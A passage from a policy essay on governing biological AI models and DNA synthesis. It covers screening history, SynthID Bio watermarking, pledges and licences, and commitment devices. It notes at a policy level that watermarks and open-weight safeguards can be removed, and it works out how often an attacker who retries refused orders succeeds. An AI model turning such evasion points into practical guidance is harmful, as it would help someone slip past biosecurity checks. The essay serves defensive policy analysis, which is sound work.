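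Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to depend on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. There may be few such measurements for the worst cases, so controlling future ones could matter a great deal. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and the authors concede that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data.

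They would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly. That seems right for public health, but nobody could recall the data afterwards. Data also cross borders easily, and the authors accept that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

### Who would pay

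Both proposals would let most developers carry on much as before and shift much of the burden to others. DNA makers would have to buy better screening software, investigate suspicious orders and explain delays to customers. Comparing the predicted structures of proteins could catch designs that sequence comparison misses, but Brackmann and colleagues note that it is expensive and could slow screening. Under the data proposal, laboratories that study dangerous viruses would have to do the paperwork and follow the restrictions. Secure research environments with enough computing power for AI are also expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building them and users to help fund their operation.

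Protein designers therefore stand to benefit if controls fall on DNA synthesis rather than on their models. Checks on DNA orders would let them go on sharing their software, whereas managed access would require them to run a service and vet its users. Jeffrey Gray and Anthony Gitter, who both opposed the secrecy around AlphaFold 3, helped write the workshop report.

Self-interest explains the data proposal less well, because most of its authors work on biosecurity, law or medicine and do not build models for a living. Some supporters of better screening also work for companies that would have to pay for it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker, is an author of *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues that calls synthesis "a key choke point". A large DNA maker may still have a commercial reason to favour strict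 screening if the same standard would burden competitors that now screen less.

An argument can suit the people who make it and still be right. This one depends on who can prevent the harm most easily and reliably. A DNA maker knows the customer and sees the sequence, while the developer of an open model usually knows neither who is using it nor what they have designed. That is a strong reason to put the main check at synthesis, but it doesn't excuse developers from taking easy precautions that would stop some dangerous designs from reaching a DNA maker. Moving the check also shifts the competitive pressure to DNA makers, because a customer refused by one can try another.

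### SynthID Bio

Developers can also make outside checks easier. In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind published SynthID Bio, a method for hiding a watermark in AI-designed proteins. Screeners have trouble with sequences unlike any in their databases, which may be harmless designs or disguised hazards, and checking each one by hand can delay research. According to Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026), the watermark would automatically show them that a design came from a trusted model with safeguards. Diggans, who reviewed the work before publication, said this would let screeners focus on the orders that need a closer look, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind creó una marca de agua invisible para detectar proteínas diseñadas* (2026).

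DeepMind's team built one watermark for protein sequences and another for structures. The sequence watermark works with ProteinMPNN, a program that chooses amino acids to fit a desired shape. A secret key slightly biases those choices, and anyone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that a sequence was produced with that bias. The watermark is part of the amino acid sequence, so it survives when somebody makes the protein. For structures, the team fine-tuned a small part of AlphaFold 3 so that it shifts predicted atom positions very slightly.

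A protein designer may worry that a mark will spoil the design, since changing even one amino acid can stop a protein from working. The team tested this with proteins designed to bind to three targets, including part of the coronavirus spike protein. The marked designs succeeded as often as the unmarked ones, bound as tightly and were as varied. This is good evidence that marks don't spoil binding proteins, but it doesn't show the same for enzymes, which must speed up a chemical reaction, or for drugs, which must also remain stable in the body.

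DeepMind has begun to test the method on whole genomes with Arc Institute and a Stanford laboratory. They used Evo 2 to design a bacteriophage with a watermarked genome, and the marked viruses functioned in early tests in bacterial cultures. The researchers have not yet published the technical details, and the marked viruses may still function less well than unmarked ones.

In DeepMind's tests, the detectors correctly identified more than 99% of marked proteins and 99.9% of unmarked ones, according to Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*. About one in 1,000 unmarked proteins would therefore appear to come from a trusted model, so a DNA maker couldn't safely use the mark as its only check.

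Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem than error. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft told Live Science that the watermarking method was "effective but brittle" because people can remove the watermark, a weakness DeepMind acknowledges. Little can be inferred from a missing watermark either, since most protein-design software is open source and adds none. Wittmann thought the field would have to move towards closed models before watermarks could become standard. Many of the protein designers who favour checks at synthesis would dislike that move.

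The watermark also makes the DNA maker's check depend partly on the developer. If a DNA maker gives marked orders less scrutiny, it is trusting the developer to have vetted its users or blocked dangerous requests. A watermark from a model with weak safeguards could then help a dangerous design get through screening.

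## DNA synthesis screening as a test of voluntary standards

For about twenty years, some companies that make synthetic DNA have screened their orders while competing with rivals that don't. Screening has been almost entirely voluntary, and as late as 2024 no country required it by law, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The industry is therefore the closest precedent for developers of biological AI models, and the best available test of whether a voluntary biosecurity standard survives price competition.

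### Screening before there was a standard

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a DNA maker in Washington State, was among the first companies to screen customers' orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens. If it found a close match, an expert at the company assessed the sequence and made sure that the customer had a legitimate use for it. Jonathan Tucker reported in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) that Blackwatch had flagged many pathogen sequences, but the follow-up checks had never identified a malicious customer. Nearly all the flagged orders were for vaccine development or basic research. Like a developer that excludes viral data, Blue Heron was paying for a precaution with no evidence that it had stopped anyone.

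Two events gave other companies reasons to screen. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 American law that made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a felony. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think DNA makers probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry.

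That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their screening. They also hoped to get regulation they considered sensible before anything bad happened. The consortium worked out how to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers be required to buy from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead. According to Tucker, they worried that binding rules would hamper research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

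### The contest of 2009

Five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and circulated a draft code of conduct the following year. Under the code, a company's software compares every order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. An expert then judges whether the closest match is a cause for concern. If it is, the company investigates the customer before filling the order. Many DNA makers already worked this way. But experts' time was expensive, and falling DNA prices left less revenue to pay for it.

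In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a cheaper standard. Software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date, and no expert would examine the matches. Screening would also have been faster, but the software could miss a dangerous sequence not on the list.

Suppliers still paying for experts might then have to drop them to compete. The government's draft guidelines relied on a simple automated comparison, and a participant at a workshop in January 2010 said that endorsing it in the final version could start a race to the bottom, in which companies that wanted cheap screening would adopt it and others would follow to stay competitive. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had helped to write the IASB code, hoped that competition between standards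 would favour the stricter one. He said "the war will be over" if enough companies joined (Lok, *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, 2009).

Critics objected that the cheaper proposal was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its supporters withdrew it by September, after only a few months. The IASB completed its code on 3 November. Its five members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai was the first outside company to sign, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009). Blue Heron and GeneArt declined because the code left important technical decisions to an expert group that would not be accountable to the companies.

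About two weeks later, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its own screening protocol. In ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (ATUM is the later name of DNA2.0), the five companies claimed to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The protocol required expert review, so by autumn the two companies that had wanted to do without experts that summer had agreed to use them.

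Tucker found only minor differences between the protocol and the IASB code, mainly in how the two groups wrote them. The IASB had let any interested company take part, whereas the largest suppliers drafted the IGSC protocol in private and kept control of later changes. Smaller companies worried that the consortium would ignore their interests.

### What members check and why they joined

IGSC members compare the complete sequence of each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one public database such as GenBank. They also check the proteins the DNA could encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. An expert reviews each worrying match and then accepts the order, rejects it or asks for further checks on the customer.

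Customers must give their institution, address and contact details, and the company checks their names against government lists of prohibited buyers. Anyone who orders sequences from regulated pathogens must also explain how they will use them. Members keep records for eight years and may refuse any order or report it to the authorities.

Pressure from customers gave these companies one reason to join. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines, and Tucker expected large buyers to gain influence as price competition reduced the number of suppliers. The IASB hoped to use this pressure by giving compliant companies a seal of approval for their websites. It considered testing them with fake orders for dangerous sequences so that buyers could trust the seal.

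The companies also knew the government was preparing guidelines. By their own account, they had consulted the FBI and other federal departments for more than three years, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch. A company with a working standard was in a good position to influence the official one. GeneArt's chief executive also cited reputation, saying the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record". Tucker added that following accepted guidelines would help a supplier defend itself if victims of an attack sued.

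The companies were under too much outside pressure for the contest to be a pure test of voluntary restraint. Maurer himself observed that screening isn't voluntary if companies can't compete without it. But fear of regulation can't fully explain why they kept the experts. Tucker considered the draft federal guidelines weaker than either industry standard, so the companies could have screened less and still complied.

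Tucker thought the standard would last because screening was not a prisoner's dilemma. Screening was cheap compared with a supplier's other costs, so a company that stopped could not undercut its rivals by much. Only about 1% of the market involved pathogen sequences, too little to sustain a company that specialised in orders others refused. In the earlier example with two developers, this would mean that restriction costs little and few customers switch.

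### Falling prices

Tucker's argument depends on the price of DNA, which has fallen sharply. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) says that it cost $300,000 to synthesise the poliovirus genome in 2002 and that the equivalent genetic material now costs less than $1,000. The time an employee needs to verify a customer doesn't fall with the price of DNA. The share of a supplier's revenue that goes on verifying a customer is

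k / (n × p)

where k is the cost of the check, n the number of orders the customer places and p the average price of an order. Institute for Progress cites a study that put the cost of a check by a human reviewer at $14.04. If a new customer places one order for $100, the check takes 14% of the revenue. If the customer returns nine times and the supplier doesn't repeat the check, the share is only 1.4%. With AI assistance the same check cost $1.18, or about 1% of a single $100 order, and was at least as accurate. The formula leaves out expert review of suspicious sequences and sales lost through refusals, but it shows why a supplier with regular customers can screen more cheaply than one that depends on small orders from strangers.

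Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, warned that falling prices were making it harder for companies that screen to compete with those that don't. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly and sometimes means turning away revenue, while providers that skip it may win the order. His company screens, so it would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its rivals, though he would have less reason to want one if those costs were trivial.

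Even so, there seems to be no public example of an IGSC member giving up screening to match a rival's price. The consortium has tightened its protocol. A 2017 revision required yearly updates to its pathogen database and limited the supply of regulated sequences to legitimate laboratories. Members also agreed to supply only verified end users, not resellers, according to SynBioBeta's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018). In 2020 the consortium added a recommendation to screen large mixtures of short DNA strands, which a buyer might join into longer ones.

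The standard has therefore lasted among the companies that adopted it, but has not reached the whole industry. The consortium still claimed about 80% of world capacity in 2018, and Williams and Kane gave roughly the same share of the industry in 2023. New suppliers outside the consortium may have grown as fast as its membership, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate. Capacity is a poor measure of protection because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and even a very small one may be enough.

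The Institute for Progress counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Companies outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) may still screen, and major Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech are members. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that smaller providers comply less consistently than large ones.

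DNA synthesis companies that don't screen orders have much the same reasons as developers who set no limits on their biological AI models. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the danger seems remote. The benefits of screening go mostly to the public, and investigators may be unable to trace misused DNA to a supplier that keeps poor records. Companies have one less excuse now that free software can check sequences at very little cost, but checking customers remains the larger expense.

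### Whether partial screening is enough

Screening resembles the weakest-link goods described earlier, but the Institute for Progress argues that this comparison leaves out deterrence. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. Thieves were deterred because they couldn't tell which cars to avoid and police could follow the signal to them.

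A short calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks suppliers at random. The chance that any one order is caught is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If the first supplier to catch the attacker alerts the police, who end the attempt, the attacker has only a 28% chance of success when placing a single order. But if suppliers merely refuse, the attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of five orders gets through is

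1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%

Reporting suspicious customers may therefore matter more than refusing them, and the agreement with the FBI may have been one of the more valuable things the first consortium did.

In a more detailed model from the Institute for Progress, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly once the share passes 50 or 60%. The institute wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and concludes that voluntary adoption will not achieve this. Its model also assumes that attackers can't easily identify the suppliers that don't screen. That assumption conflicts with the IASB's idea of a public seal, which would help responsible buyers choose a supplier but would also show attackers which ones to avoid.

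### From guidance to mandates

HHS published its final guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first national guidance of its kind in the world. It was voluntary, even for companies that supplied federally funded researchers, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. The race to the bottom that the workshop participant had feared did not happen, because IGSC members kept using their stricter protocol.

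Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, which found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was pervasive. The report still suggested giving companies a stronger incentive to screen by requiring federal grantees and contractors to use only compliant suppliers, since these buyers bought a very large share of the DNA sold in the United States.

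The government revised the guidance in 2023 to also cover makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, and customers who pass on dangerous sequences, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from companies that followed the screening rules. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

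Nine days after that date, Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement, which took another eighteen months. The delay left the federal requirement uncertain, yet leading DNA makers did not campaign for laxer rules. In June 2026 Twist Bioscience and Ansa signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. The costs of such a rule would fall mainly on companies other than the AI developers, but it would bind the DNA makers that signed.

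The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA). The suppliers must use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST will test both systems and suppliers with simulated attacks. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board first proposed using research money this way.

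The funding rule can influence companies outside the United States. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. But the rule doesn't cover private buyers, and a company that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also change the rule without consulting Congress.

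Two bills in Congress would go further. A January 2026 bill sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would direct the Department of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress.

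The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and its government has called mandatory screening a priority. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that a British mandate would prevent £3.50 in pandemic damage for every £1 spent. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one.

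Voluntary screening may have delayed these laws, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory of self-regulation would predict. But it also created a group of companies that wanted a law and showed legislators that screening was practical. Mehta and Hopkins warn, however, that a badly designed mandate could protect large suppliers from smaller competitors, because large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily.

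### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

The two industry programmes that Askell and colleagues compared suggest why the IGSC kept its members' support but could not ensure that everyone screened well. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Participating companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first the programme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

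In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic releases to compare participating chemical companies with others in the industry, adjusting for plant size and type. They found no evidence that participation made companies improve faster, and participants improved more slowly than the others. They concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's good name without following its codes. Companies did not join at random, so some unmeasured difference could have contributed to the result. The codes also covered more than toxic releases. Still, the study gives strong reason not to treat membership as proof of good conduct.

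American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced staff from across the industry to inspect each plant and rate its performance. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance costs. INPO also has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant.

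INPO had another advantage that DNA makers and AI developers lack. When it was founded, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a careful operator did not risk losing customers to a careless one that charged less. The operators also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

The IGSC looks more like early Responsible Care. Its founding announcement listed five duties for members but no outside inspections and no penalty for neglecting those duties. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". King and Lenox's finding doesn't prove that IGSC members screen badly. A dishonest member also runs more risk of being caught than a chemical company did, because anyone can test a DNA supplier by placing a fake order. The new American policy brings screening closer to the nuclear system. NIST will test suppliers, and those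 that fail could lose federally funded customers.

### How far the precedent applies to biological AI

The DNA synthesis industry was unusually well suited to a voluntary standard. In 2009, five companies could agree on a screening protocol and plausibly claim to represent most of the world's capacity. Biological AI models have far too many developers for a similar agreement, although a few of them could still set a standard for the largest genome models.

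DNA makers also sell a physical product to repeat customers, so they can check the buyer at each order and correct a screening mistake before the next order. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't screen users after release and may never hear from them.

Uncertainty would fail as a deterrent for the same reason. A criminal who orders dangerous DNA risks alerting a supplier that keeps records and talks to the police. Someone who downloads an unrestricted model takes almost no risk and knows in advance which models to avoid, because developers usually announce which data they excluded.

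Benchtop synthesisers are a closer parallel to open weights, because they let users make DNA without placing an order that anyone could screen. The American policy requires each machine to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A developer can't easily do this with open weights, since a skilled user can remove a software check. Even for the machines, the work is at an early stage. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio that nobody seems to work full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

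The precedent applies best to companies that offer biological models through a hosted service. Like DNA makers, they have repeat customers, keep records and can refuse requests, and large drug companies could insist on screening as AstraZeneca did. A standard for these companies could probably survive some price competition if the checks were cheap and important customers asked for them. But the DNA industry had both advantages and still left gaps that governments are now trying to close. It also never had to compete with a rival that gave away unlimited copies of the product.

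## Whether a developer can bind itself through pledges and licences

DNA makers kept screening partly because important customers asked for it. A developer without such customers could instead try to bind itself with a commitment device, such as a promise that it would lose something by breaking. Savers do this when they expect to be tempted to withdraw money early and choose an account that charges a fee for it.

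The account works because the terms are clear, the bank sees every withdrawal, the bank can charge the fee, and the saver can't cancel the fee alone. A developer's promise needs the same features: clear terms, visible breaches, somebody able to punish them, and a high cost of reversal. If G is what a developer would gain by dropping a limit, it has a financial reason to keep the limit while

G < q × F + R

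Here q is the chance that somebody notices a breach and punishes it, F is the developer's loss from the punishment, and R is the cost of making the change, such as further training. Vague terms lower q, because people have to agree that a breach happened before they can punish it.

Suppose a developer would gain $1 million by dropping a limit and lose $2 million if punished, and the change itself costs nothing. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected penalty is only $200,000, so the developer still gains by breaking its promise. If a funder checks every release and the chance rises to 80%, the expected penalty is $1.6 million, so the developer does better by keeping its promise. But if the developer may withdraw the promise before acting, there is no breach to punish, and only R can still deter it.

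### The protein designers' pledge of 2024

The field's best-known pledge grew out of a meeting in Seattle on 25 October 2023. There, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington brought together academics, companies, funders and government representatives, including some from the White House. In the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the organisers announced that they would help develop voluntary guidelines for researchers. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the Asilomar conference of 1975 had been their "explicit model". After Asilomar, however, the agency that funded much of the scientists' research soon enforced rules similar to theirs.

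The resulting statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), came out on 8 March 2024. More than 90 researchers had signed by then, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counted 154 signatories from 28 countries, and by 24 April 2025 the list had 186 names. The counts may not be strictly comparable, because Rosetta Commons included Yann LeCun and Raj Panjabi in its 154, while the pledge's website lists both as supporters, a separate category that anyone can join.

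Signatories make ten promises. They will do research that benefits society, support outbreak responses, buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and help improve that screening. They will evaluate their own software and reduce any meaningful risks, support better evaluation methods, and review the field's risks at regular secure meetings. They will also report research practices that raise concerns, communicate the benefits and risks of their work, and revise the commitments as needed.

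The promise about buying DNA is the clearest, because anyone with access to a laboratory's invoices could check it. Many American signatories will also soon risk losing federal research money under the November 2026 policy if they buy DNA from uncertified suppliers.

The promise to evaluate software matters more for limits on models, and it is much looser. The drafters suggest testing models before release and restricting any whose risks the developer can't resolve. But each signatory decides which risks are meaningful and carries out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them". If two signatories built the same model, one could publish the weights while the other vetted every user, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The drafters also warned against using safety as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science", and a signatory accused of releasing too much could quote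 that warning in its defence.

Scientists signed as individuals, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) explained that their signatures did not imply endorsement by their institutions. Alexander Rives, a co-founder of EvolutionaryScale, is listed under New York University. No Google DeepMind researchers signed at first, but two had done so by April 2025. No signatory names Chai Discovery, Isomorphic Labs or Nabla as an employer. One advantage of a personal promise is that scientists take it with them when they change jobs. But a company's managers can approve a model's release regardless of what the staff who built it have signed.

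The pledge's organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce it, and the text contains no procedure for investigating complaints or removing a signatory. Most signatories who break a commitment risk only the disapproval of their colleagues.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) welcomed the pledge in *AI and biosecurity*, and two of them had signed it as supporters. But they argued that voluntary commitments "cannot stand alone". Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard way of assessing the risks. A sincere signatory could therefore release a dangerous model without realising it. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the commitments as containing many principles but relatively few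 concrete actions.

No public audit appears to have checked whether signatories kept their promises. Neither the Washington event that Rosetta Commons described nor the workshop behind the report by Rivera and colleagues seems to have measured compliance. Few models in Epoch AI's database have safeguards, which suggests that the pledge has not changed common practice, but many of their developers may never have signed it.

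Auditing the pledge would take fairly little work. Researchers could collect the models that the 186 signatories have published since March 2024 and check whether the papers report a safety evaluation and disclose risks, as the pledge recommends. Careful people may be more likely to sign, so the fairest test would compare each person's papers before and after signing. If nothing changed, the pledge would resemble the early years of Responsible Care, when chemical companies gained a good reputation without cutting pollution any faster.

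### What the licences forbid

Unlike the pledge, a use-restriction licence gives someone grounds to sue. When Chai Discovery released its structure-prediction model Chai-1 in September 2024, it attached conditions that mostly protected its business. Chai Discovery's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) opens by banning the use of the model or its outputs to train other AI models with more than 10,000 parameters, a tiny number by modern standards. The same clause bars users from using them to improve any other technology for predicting protein structures or designing proteins and drugs.

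The second clause required users to credit Chai and to pass its restrictions on to anyone who received their results. People who downloaded the model could not use it commercially, offer it as a service or use it to discover drugs. People who used Chai's website could not benchmark the service against other technology or feed its results into another AI model.

The third clause dealt with deception, such as hiding that a design came from the model. Only the fourth came close to addressing biosecurity. It prohibited illegal and malicious activities, including attempts to get round safety filters, but did not mention pathogens, toxins or weapons. It would cover someone building a biological weapon, because that is a crime, although it gave no guidance to a scientist whose project was legal but hazardous.

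Chai reserved the right to decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as malicious. Users who broke the rules could be suspended or lose their right to use the model. Chai could also rewrite the policy, but the new version would not bind existing users until at least 30 days after Chai posted it.

Chai Discovery later dropped the restrictions on downloaded copies. It now offers the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which is also the licence given in the model card for *Chai-1*. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and sell the software if they keep the legal notices, and it does not list forbidden uses. In *Chai-1 on Modal*, ljmartin, a user of both Chai-1 and its rival Boltz-1, inferred that Chai was responding to interest in Boltz-1, which already allowed commercial use. That is one person's guess, but it fits the pattern of a commercial restriction losing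 its value once a free alternative appears. Chai had put its ban on malicious use in the same document as its commercial terms, so neither now applies to people who download the model.

Google DeepMind has kept tighter control of AlphaFold 3. Applicants for the weights have to name their organisation and link to a public website that confirms it exists, and Google DeepMind can use its download records to investigate violations. For the company's DNA model, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows Google to respond to a breach by revoking the user's rights, requiring the user to delete every copy, and asking a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop. The terms prohibit "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities" but don't name any biological hazard.

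Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, sets more specific limits. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), users may not reconstruct "sequences of concern" or restricted biological agents, do research related to biological weapons, or breach biosecurity standards. Biohub may monitor how people use its services and suspend those who break the rules, but it can change the policy at any time.

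| Terms | Commercial use | Biological weapons or pathogens named | Main response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Discovery, 2024 policy for downloaded copies | Forbidden | No | Suspend or end the right to use the model |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome weights | Forbidden | No | Revoke rights, require deletion, seek an injunction |
| Biohub, services | Not forbidden by the policy | Yes | Suspend or end access |
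| Apache 2.0, current licence for Chai-1 | Allowed | No | None for misuse |

### Who could sue, and for what

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence, so if it loses interest in doing so, the licence will usually go unenforced. The victims of an attack could sue for negligence, but they, like other developers and the public, are not parties to the licence and could not usually claim that the attacker had broken it.

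Contract law also protects a developer's revenue better than it protects the public. Damages for breach of contract compensate the developer for its own loss. If a drug company secretly uses a non-commercial model, the developer has lost a fee that a court can estimate. If someone uses the model to design a pathogen, the developer may have lost almost nothing under the contract, while other people suffer nearly all the harm. Google's AlphaGenome terms require users to cover its costs if a third party sues over their unlawful use, but that does little good if the user cannot be traced or has no money.

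An injunction works only against someone the developer can identify and who will obey a court. The developer may also struggle to act against someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted the licence. It could try suing for copyright infringement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

Licences therefore deter a partner company far more than they deter an anonymous attacker. The company has assets, a reputation and lawyers who read the terms, and future investors may ask which software it used to find its drugs. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Open License Agreement*, which covers a small protein model, requires companies to label drugs found with the model "Generated with ESM", including in public disclosures to regulators. Both q and F in the inequality are high for such a company. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous and already risks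 prison has little reason to fear losing the right to use the model.

Universities also take the terms seriously. Boston University requires each AlphaFold 3 user on its shared computing cluster to request their own copy of the weights. Monash University in Australia also leaves users to obtain the weights themselves and recommends legal advice for projects that may have commercial interests. Licences can evidently change how identifiable institutions behave, though neither example involves a biosecurity rule.

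Even well-enforced licence restrictions bind only the user. Chai, Google and EvolutionaryScale all reserved the right to amend their terms, and any developer can waive a restriction or offer a looser licence. Apache 2.0 does bind the developer, because it grants an irrevocable copyright licence. A developer that chooses it can release later models under stricter terms but can't withdraw the permission it has already given. Standard licences can therefore commit a developer to openness much more firmly than to restraint.

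To bind itself, a developer would have to give someone else the right to object. For example, a grant contract could forbid the developer from loosening a model's biosecurity terms without the funder's consent, and let the funder reclaim its money if the developer loosened them anyway.

### Training data, hosted access and published weights

Technical choices can hold a developer back even when nobody monitors it, because they raise R, the effort needed to make the change. To restore excluded viral genomes to a finished model, engineers would have to train the model further and test it again. This may take little effort, however, since outsiders fine-tuned the first Evo on such genomes soon after its release.

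Excluding data from training also binds a developer for only one model at a time. When the developer trains the next model, it can include that data at little extra cost, unless it was planning to reuse the old dataset.

The ESM protein models show how hard it can be to tell whether a limit on one model was kept for the next. The EvolutionaryScale team that filtered the training data for the open version of ESM3 later moved to Biohub, which released ESMC in May 2026. Biohub's model card, *ESMC 6B*, names three large collections of protein sequences as the training data, and its launch announcement (Biohub, 2026) does not mention biosecurity filtering. Neither document settles whether Biohub excluded the same data again. The team may well have considered doing so, since Jassi Pannu, who worked on safety for Evo 2, co-wrote the ESMC preprint.

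Limits on hosted access are even easier to reverse. A company can admit more users or block fewer requests by changing a setting, and outsiders may not notice. It can tighten the rules just as quickly after discovering a hazard, which is a good reason to host a model, but hosting does not commit the company to keeping its limits.

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to decide to stay closed again and again, but it only has to decide to open once. If there is a 10% chance each year that it will publish a model's weights, the chance that it will have done so within ten years is

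1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A developer could make publication harder by encrypting the weights and giving an outside institution part of the key. This would work only if the developer kept no usable copy and the institution was willing to refuse to release its part when asked.

### Public-benefit companies and non-profits

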